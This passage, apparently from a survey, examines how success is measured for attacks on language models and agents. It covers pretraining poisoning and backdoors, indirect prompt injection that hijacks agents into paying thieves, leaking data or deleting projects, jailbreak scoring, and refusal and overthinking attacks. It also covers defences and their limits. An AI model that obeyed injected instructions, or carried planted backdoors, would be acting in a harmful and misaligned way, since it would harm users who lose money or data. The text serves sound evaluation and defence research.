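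"Near-constant" therefore means that the number of poisoned samples needed hardly changes with the amount of clean data. The number can still depend on the attacker's goal and the training method, and 250 is the figure for making a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as a backdoor that makes a model take harmful actions only in certain situations, requires more poisoned samples.

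### Four goals in pre-training

A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared four attack goals under the same conditions. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then post-trained every model to be a helpful and harmless chatbot and measured how much of the attack's effect remained.

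| Goal | Trigger needed | Measure | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of answers with a perplexity above 100 | Up to 100% |
| Revealing the text of the prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt's tokens repeated in the answer | More than a hand-written attack obtained from clean models, except on the smallest model |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier rates unsafe | No consistent increase |
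| False or biased statements | No | Share of comparisons in which the model prefers the attacker's answer | A consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

The last goal affects every user who asks about the topic. The poison consisted of conversations in which the assistant always favoured one product over another, or one false statement over a true one. One poisoned model claimed that California is larger than Texas. To test whether the models had learned more than fixed sentences, the researchers trained them on 40 phrasings of each question and tested them on 10 others.

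Zhang and colleagues report in their summary that three of the four attacks persist, meaning that they still have a measurable effect after post-training. This standard is low, so it covers effects of very different sizes, from a modest shift in product preferences to gibberish in nearly every answer. The measures differ in how much they favor the attacker. For prompt theft, Zhang and colleagues also counted the best of ten attempts, which suits a thief who can ask repeatedly but not an attacker who gets only one try.

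The paper also reports that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough to make a model produce gibberish. Because each run was expensive, the researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only with this attack, their most effective. The minimum for the other goals is unknown, though 0.1% was enough for two of them.

For gibberish, the two studies agree fairly well when the poison is counted in tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 0.001% of the training data (1 million tokens) worked, but a tenth of that was not clearly effective. In the later study by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens) worked and 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) failed. The agreement is only approximate because the documents had different formats and the studies measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted answers above a threshold, while Souly and colleagues reported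 an average increase, which doesn't show how many answers were gibberish.

A planted behaviour may be less likely to survive post-training if that training works against it. Ordinary post-training contains few examples that would teach a model not to produce gibberish after a strange phrase, but many refusals of harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found a similar effect with their language-switch backdoor. When they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia, and about 100 such examples brought its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%. These experiments were small, and other researchers have found backdoors that survived safety training in larger models, although they planted those backdoors after pre-training.

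Although the attack on safety training failed, it often made the models produce repetitive nonsense when the trigger was present, instead of the harmful answer the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the full pattern, and that a more capable model trained on enough poisoned data might learn it. If they had counted any abnormal answer as a success, they would have reported that this attack persists too.

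## Language models and agents: disruption, hijacking and useful output

A language model answers in free text, so it has no fixed list of wrong labels. An agent is a language model that can also use tools such as email, a web browser or a bank account, so its mistakes can include actions. What counts as a successful attack still depends on the attacker's goal. For generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, Vassilev and colleagues keep the three goals of violating availability, integrity or privacy. They add a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions, for example to obtain instructions the model should refuse to give.

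In misuse enablement, the attacker is usually the user, who types the request directly. In the other three cases, the attacker may be an outsider who hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the system will read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and its victim is often the user.

Suppose the company with the face classifier also gives its finance director an agent that reads her email and pays invoices. An outsider could send her an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to pay him, forward her security codes, or stop working. Each of the first two attacks succeeds only if the agent takes a particular action, while the third succeeds if the invoices stay unpaid, whatever the agent does instead.

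### Three measures for an agent under attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates applications for office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. It includes 97 tasks that a user might give an agent, such as paying a bill, and 27 that an attacker might want done, such as sending the attacker money. Pairing the two kinds within each application gives 629 test cases. After each run, a small program checks the simulated mailbox or account to see which tasks the agent completed. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because injected text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

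They report three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

They sometimes call the complement of utility under attack the untargeted attack success rate.

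In an invented test of 100 attacked runs, the director's agent does the following:

| | Attacker's task done | Attacker's task not done |
|---|---|---|
| User's task done | 5 | 50 |
| User's task not done | 15 | 30 |

The targeted success rate is 20%. Utility under attack is 50%, which excludes the five runs in which the agent did both tasks, because those runs had a harmful side effect. The untargeted rate is therefore also 50%. But if the agent solves 80% of the same tasks without an attack, it would have failed in about 20 runs anyway, so the attack accounts for only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

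The measured disruption depends on how a tester treats the five runs with both outcomes. With a classifier, every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but an agent can pay the thief and then pay the invoice. If the tester checks only whether the invoice was paid, utility under attack rises to 55% and the disruption due to the attack falls to 25 points. By that check, an attacker who always let the agent finish the user's work could have a targeted success rate of 100% and cause no measured disruption.

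### Results that depend on the measure

Debenedetti and colleagues tested ten models with an injected message that told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. These are five of the results:

| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Points lost | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 27.0 | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 18.9 | 47.7% |
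| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 14.2 | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 9.4 | 28.6% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 0.3 | 1.0% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted hijacking better than GPT-4o but lost more of its usefulness. The same was true of Claude 3 Opus compared with GPT-4 Turbo. Command-R+ was bad at the tasks even without the attack, which barely changed its performance, so its untargeted success rate of 75%, by far the highest of the five, overstates its vulnerability.

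The same problem appears within a single model. Against GPT-4o, the least effective of four injected messages had a targeted success rate of 3.7% and an untargeted rate of 32.8%. GPT-4o failed 31.0% of the tasks with no attack, so the message raised the failure rate by only about two percentage points. An agent's untargeted rate therefore means little without its benign utility, the share of tasks it completes when it is not under attack.

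The GPT-4o row also suggests that the program didn't always detect side effects. Utility under attack and targeted success add up to 97.8%. If no run counted towards both, the agent did neither task in 2.2% of runs and solved 96% of the user's tasks when the attack failed, compared with 69% when nobody attacked. It seems more likely that some runs counted as successes for both the user and the attacker.

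Debenedetti and colleagues also tried messages meant only to make the agent stop working. None of them disrupted the user's task clearly more than the message with a specific malicious goal. Similarly, Croce and Hein found that aiming at particular labels was a good way to find errors of any kind in image classifiers.

Judging a defence only by how well it stops targeted attacks can mislead a buyer, because the defence may also stop the agent from doing useful work. One detector reads everything the tools return and aborts the run if it suspects an injection. In these tests it cut the targeted success rate against GPT-4o to about 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%. Those aborted runs would help an outsider who wanted the director's invoices to go unpaid. Another defence made the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted text. That cut targeted success to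 7.5% and raised utility under attack to 56%. It can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attacker's, which was true of 17% of the test cases.

An attack's measured success also depends on how much the attacker demands. In one travel task, the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email him the user's personal information. The GPT-4o agent often did one of these but never both. Each of those partial runs scored zero, although an unwanted hotel booking alone could harm the user.

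### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents that begin to follow an attacker's instructions from agents that complete the attacker's goal. The researchers used working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could do only what an ordinary member can, such as write a post or report a problem. The attacker's 21 goals included deleting a project, changing the user's email address and obtaining an access key. The researchers combined each goal with two easy user tasks and two ways of presenting the attacker's instructions, which gave 84 runs per agent.

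A language model judged from the agent's actions and written reasoning whether the attack had diverted the agent from the user's task. Fixed rules determined from the website's final state whether the attacker's goal, or the user's, had been met.

| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal met | User's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
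| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained to rank instructions by source | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o, with labelled screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |

Across all the set-ups tested, agents began the attacker's task in 16% to 86% of runs and finished it in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues labelled the actions of one GPT-4o agent by hand to see where the attacks failed. The agent's first action served the attacker in nearly half of the cases, but later it sometimes returned to the user's task and often clicked on something irrelevant. They call this protection "security by incompetence".

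A diverted agent can still complete the user's task. The o1 agent was diverted in 72 of its 84 runs and met the user's goal in 59, so it must have met the goal in at least 47 of the 72 diverted runs. The share of diverted runs therefore measures how often an attacker gains some influence, not the harm the attacker wanted or the harm to the user's task.

With GPT-4o-mini, the attacker never achieved his goal, but the agent met the user's goal in fewer than a third of the runs. It is unclear how much the attack contributed to these failures, because the researchers measured performance without attacks on a different, harder set of tasks.

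Which attack looks stronger also depends on whether the measure is diverting the agent or achieving the attacker's goal. Some instructions appeared openly on the page, while others were hidden inside a link. Against o1, hidden instructions diverted the agent in 97.6% of runs and achieved the goal in 9.5%, while open instructions diverted it in 73.8% and achieved the goal in 23.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 81.0% and 0% for hidden instructions and 26.2% and 7.1% for open ones. Each percentage is based on 42 runs, so the differences in completed attacks amount to only a few runs.

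Later papers have used the term "attack success" for both figures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for success rates "between 16% and 86%", which are the rates of diversion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) also counts diversion as success in its own tests, to be cautious. That is reasonable for a defence that aims to keep the agent from following injected instructions at all. *SIR* (2026), by contrast, counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's command while still pursuing the user's goal, which suits an attacker who wants the user to notice nothing.

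In the invented test of the director's agent, these definitions would give very different rates:

| The attack succeeds if | Used in | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| the agent does the attacker's task | AgentDojo, WASP | 20% |
| it does so while still pursuing the user's task | *SIR* | 5% to 20% |
| the agent is diverted from the user's task | WASP, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* | 20% to 100% |
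| the user's task fails or has harmful side effects | AgentDojo | 50% |

The ranges arise because the four outcomes in the example don't show what the agent attempted. An agent might try to pay the thief, fail, and then pay the invoice correctly.

### Whether stronger agents have closed the gap

If incompetence protects users, more capable agents should put them in more danger. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. It tests agents that operate a whole computer with mouse and keyboard. The agent looks something up on a forum, in a chat or in a shared folder, then carries out a task on the user's machine, such as installing software. The benchmark combines 9 user goals with 24 attacker goals, each pair in four versions, for 864 cases. The attacker wants to steal files, alter data or disable parts of the computer.

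When the researchers started the agents on the page containing the injected text, agents attempted the attacker's task in up to 92.5% of cases and completed it in up to 66.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed it in 42.9%, and OpenAI's Operator, the most resistant agent in this setting, in 7.6%. Starting on that page meant that agents couldn't avoid the attack simply by failing to find it.

In a more realistic test, where the agents had to find the page themselves, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed the attacker's task in 83% of cases. It must have attempted the task in all of those cases, so its attempt and completion rates can differ by at most 17 points. The gap for o1 in WASP was 69 points. The tasks and definitions differ, but for at least one strong agent, inability to finish the attacker's task no longer offered much protection.

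The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed the attacker's task in 50% of cases. Liao and colleagues describe it as the strongest agent they tested and attribute the improvement to better defences against injection. So the gap may close either because agents finish more of the attacks they start or because they start fewer.

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* that WASP's original attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They therefore strengthened the attacks on WASP's GitLab site. They gave the agent a user task that required it to read the attacker's text carefully, made that text less conspicuous, and had another model rewrite failed attacks for up to five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 then met the attacker's goal in 17% of runs (±8 points). They treat this figure as a lower bound because stronger attacks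 might succeed more often.

Claude Sonnet 4 also completed the user's task in 97% of those attacked runs, compared with 100% without attacks. Taken at face value, these averages mean that in at least 14% of runs the agent did what both the user and the attacker wanted. Anyone who measured only disruption would have found a drop of three percentage points in task completion and might have concluded that the attacks hardly worked.

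An attack's success rate can be low because the agent couldn't have done the attacker's task even if it had tried. AgentDojo, which now has over 900 pairs of tasks, offers a way to check this. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how testers can give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails then too, its failure under attack isn't evidence of resistance.

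### Guarantees against hijacking that leave disruption possible

An agent that stops immediately has an attack success rate of zero, but it does nothing for the user. Evtimov and colleagues therefore also measured whether the agent completed the user's goal, and newer work on defences usually reports usefulness too. For example, *StepGuard* (2026) places a second model in front of the agent's tools and measures both attack success and task utility on AgentDojo.

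Some defences now offer a guarantee instead of a lower rate of successful attacks. Nikolić and colleagues hide from the agent everything on a web page that outsiders could have written. The agent can only ask a separate model about the hidden content, and that model must answer in a restricted form such as yes or no, a number or a date. A sentence with instructions can't pass through this channel, and no attack in their tests succeeded.

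The guarantee covers only instructions, though, and a wrong answer in the right form can still do damage. The researchers asked a model to play an attacker who controls every such answer and to look for goals he could reach. Most of what it found would make the agent less useful. For example, the attacker could report that an action had failed, so that the agent tried again or gave up. More seriously, he could steer the agent to the wrong project or make it add the wrong person as a contributor, but both require him to anticipate the user's task. The paper excludes attacks on availability from its scope.

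Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, argue that even a single yes or no can send an agent down a path the attacker has prepared. Their agent therefore checks a value from an untrusted source before acting on it. One part of the system uses only trusted sources to work out what the value should look like, without seeing the untrusted value, and a fixed rule then compares the two. An attacker can make this check fail but can't get a value of his choice through it. In the terms used for classifiers, the design blocks the targeted attack and accepts some risk of the untargeted one.

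For a payment this is usually the right compromise, since an unpaid invoice does less harm than a payment to a thief. It might be wrong for an agent that orders medicine. Defences with the same security score also differ a good deal in how much they reduce an agent's ordinary usefulness. On an extended version of the RedTeamCUA tasks, Seip and colleagues' agent completed 86.2% of the tasks, while an earlier design with the same underlying model, which keeps its planner from seeing the screen, completed 18.5%. No attacks on the new agent succeeded.

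### Forbidden help: any answer or a useful one

In misuse, the person making the request is the attacker, and the correct output is a refusal. A jailbreak is an attempt to get around that refusal. The simplest score counts any answer except a refusal as a success, so it resembles an untargeted measure, in which any incorrect output counts. Vassilev and colleagues describe some attack programs that search for wording that makes the model begin its answer with words of agreement, but the rest of the answer can be nonsense, which this score would still count as a success.

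Most people who want forbidden help need it to be correct. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), by Souly, Lu and colleagues, proposes a score that takes this into account:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

Here r is 1 if the model refuses and 0 otherwise, while s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 0 to 1. A vague answer that agrees to help might get 0.25 for both and score 0.25 overall, whereas a count of non-refusals would score it 1.

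The researchers tested a published claim that translating forbidden requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and the answers they got were of little use. They also applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and found that the methods best at preventing refusals tended to make the model less accurate. A success rate based on refusals can therefore rise while the attacker gets less useful answers.

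The rating of how convincing an answer is has a weakness, because a wrong answer can convince a judge who doesn't know the subject. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem with questions that have known answers. The researchers made models refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics, used eight jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and marked the results. They define the tax as

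(A₀ − A_J) / A₀

where A₀ is the accuracy of the original model and A_J the accuracy of the answers obtained with the jailbreak. All the jailbreaks got past the refusals in the mathematics tests, but the loss of accuracy was as high as 92%.

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and a jailbreak gets it to answer 90% of them. With a tax of 50%, 40% of those answers are correct, so the attacker gets correct answers to 36% of the questions. With a tax of 92%, the attacker gets correct answers to about 6%. The non-refusal rate is 90% in both cases.

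Mathematics is a stand-in for the requests that worry developers, and the loss of accuracy on those requests may differ. The loss probably matters less to someone who needs one fact the model has memorised than to someone who needs a long calculation, where a single mistake spoils the result. It also matters less to someone who can check the answers and try again.

Agents make usefulness easier to observe, because a harmful task often has a recognisable result. AgentHarm, a benchmark that *StepGuard* uses, gives agents openly malicious multi-step tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment, and tests whether the agents refuse or complete the work. An agent that agrees to a fraud but fails at the second step hasn't refused, but it has been of little use to the fraudster.

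Counting every non-refusal still makes sense for some purposes. A screenshot of an offensive answer can embarrass a company even if the answer is inaccurate. A developer may also want to know how often safety training fails, because a later model that fails in the same way could give useful help. But the count should not be reported as an estimate of how much help criminals can get.

### Making a model refuse, or think for too long

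A system can also fail its users by refusing too much. Many companies connect a language model to a collection of documents, which it searches before answering. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who can add a single document to the collection may be able to block the answer to a chosen question. The system retrieves the document and declines to answer, as if it lacked the information or an answer would be unsafe.

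Like the focused attack on a spam filter, this attack reduces availability for one chosen item without affecting the rest. Safety training also helps the attacker, because a refusal on safety grounds looks like normal behaviour.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish injected text that makes a model useless in general from text that disables one ability, such as web search. They also describe instructions that make the model carry out a long task before it answers, or change characters in its output so that other programs can't process it. They give no success rates for these methods.

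The last method is related to sponge examples, which make a network use more time or energy. It has become more relevant with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *OverThink* (2025), Kumar, Roh and colleagues put decoy problems into material that such a model would read. The model worked on both the decoys and the user's question, and still gave a suitable answer. The attack increased reasoning tokens up to 18-fold on one set of questions and up to 46-fold on another.

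At the higher figure, a question that normally takes 500 tokens of reasoning takes 23,000. The user waits longer, and whoever runs the application pays for the tokens. Since the answer remains acceptable, measuring utility under attack or targeted success would not reveal the problem unless the test had a time limit or a budget. Agents can also get stuck without producing any answer. *When Bots Take the Bait* mentions attacks that trap them in endless loops until they use up their resources.

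### What evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent benchmarks for agents mostly measure hijacking, meaning whether the agent did the particular thing the attacker wanted. Unlike leaderboards for image classifiers, they treat the targeted goal as the main one, which suits systems that can send money or delete files. Many also report whether the user's task still succeeded, but usually to check whether a defence makes the agent less useful. The injected texts in those tests are written to hijack the agent, so the resulting loss of utility is at best a rough estimate of what an attacker who only wanted disruption could achieve.

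In RedTeamCUA, the attacker's goals include compromising availability by making the agent damage the user's data or computer. These attacks are targeted with respect to the agent's behavior, because the agent has to carry out a particular harmful action. They don't test whether an outsider can make the agent itself slow or useless.

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, are harder to check. Evtimov and colleagues complain that developers often keep the benchmarks used in them private, so others can't repeat the measurements. The names of public tests can also mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) lists StrongREJECT among its jailbreak tests but reports how often graders judged the model's answers not unsafe. That rate measures compliance with OpenAI's rules, not how useful the unsafe answers would be to an attacker.

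Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reports that targeted prompt injection succeeded more often when the attacker had more attempts. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, the attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time, so some of the tested situations must be much harder to exploit than others. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to an outsider who can send the finance director only one email before someone notices, and the hundred-attempt rate to a spammer who can send thousands.
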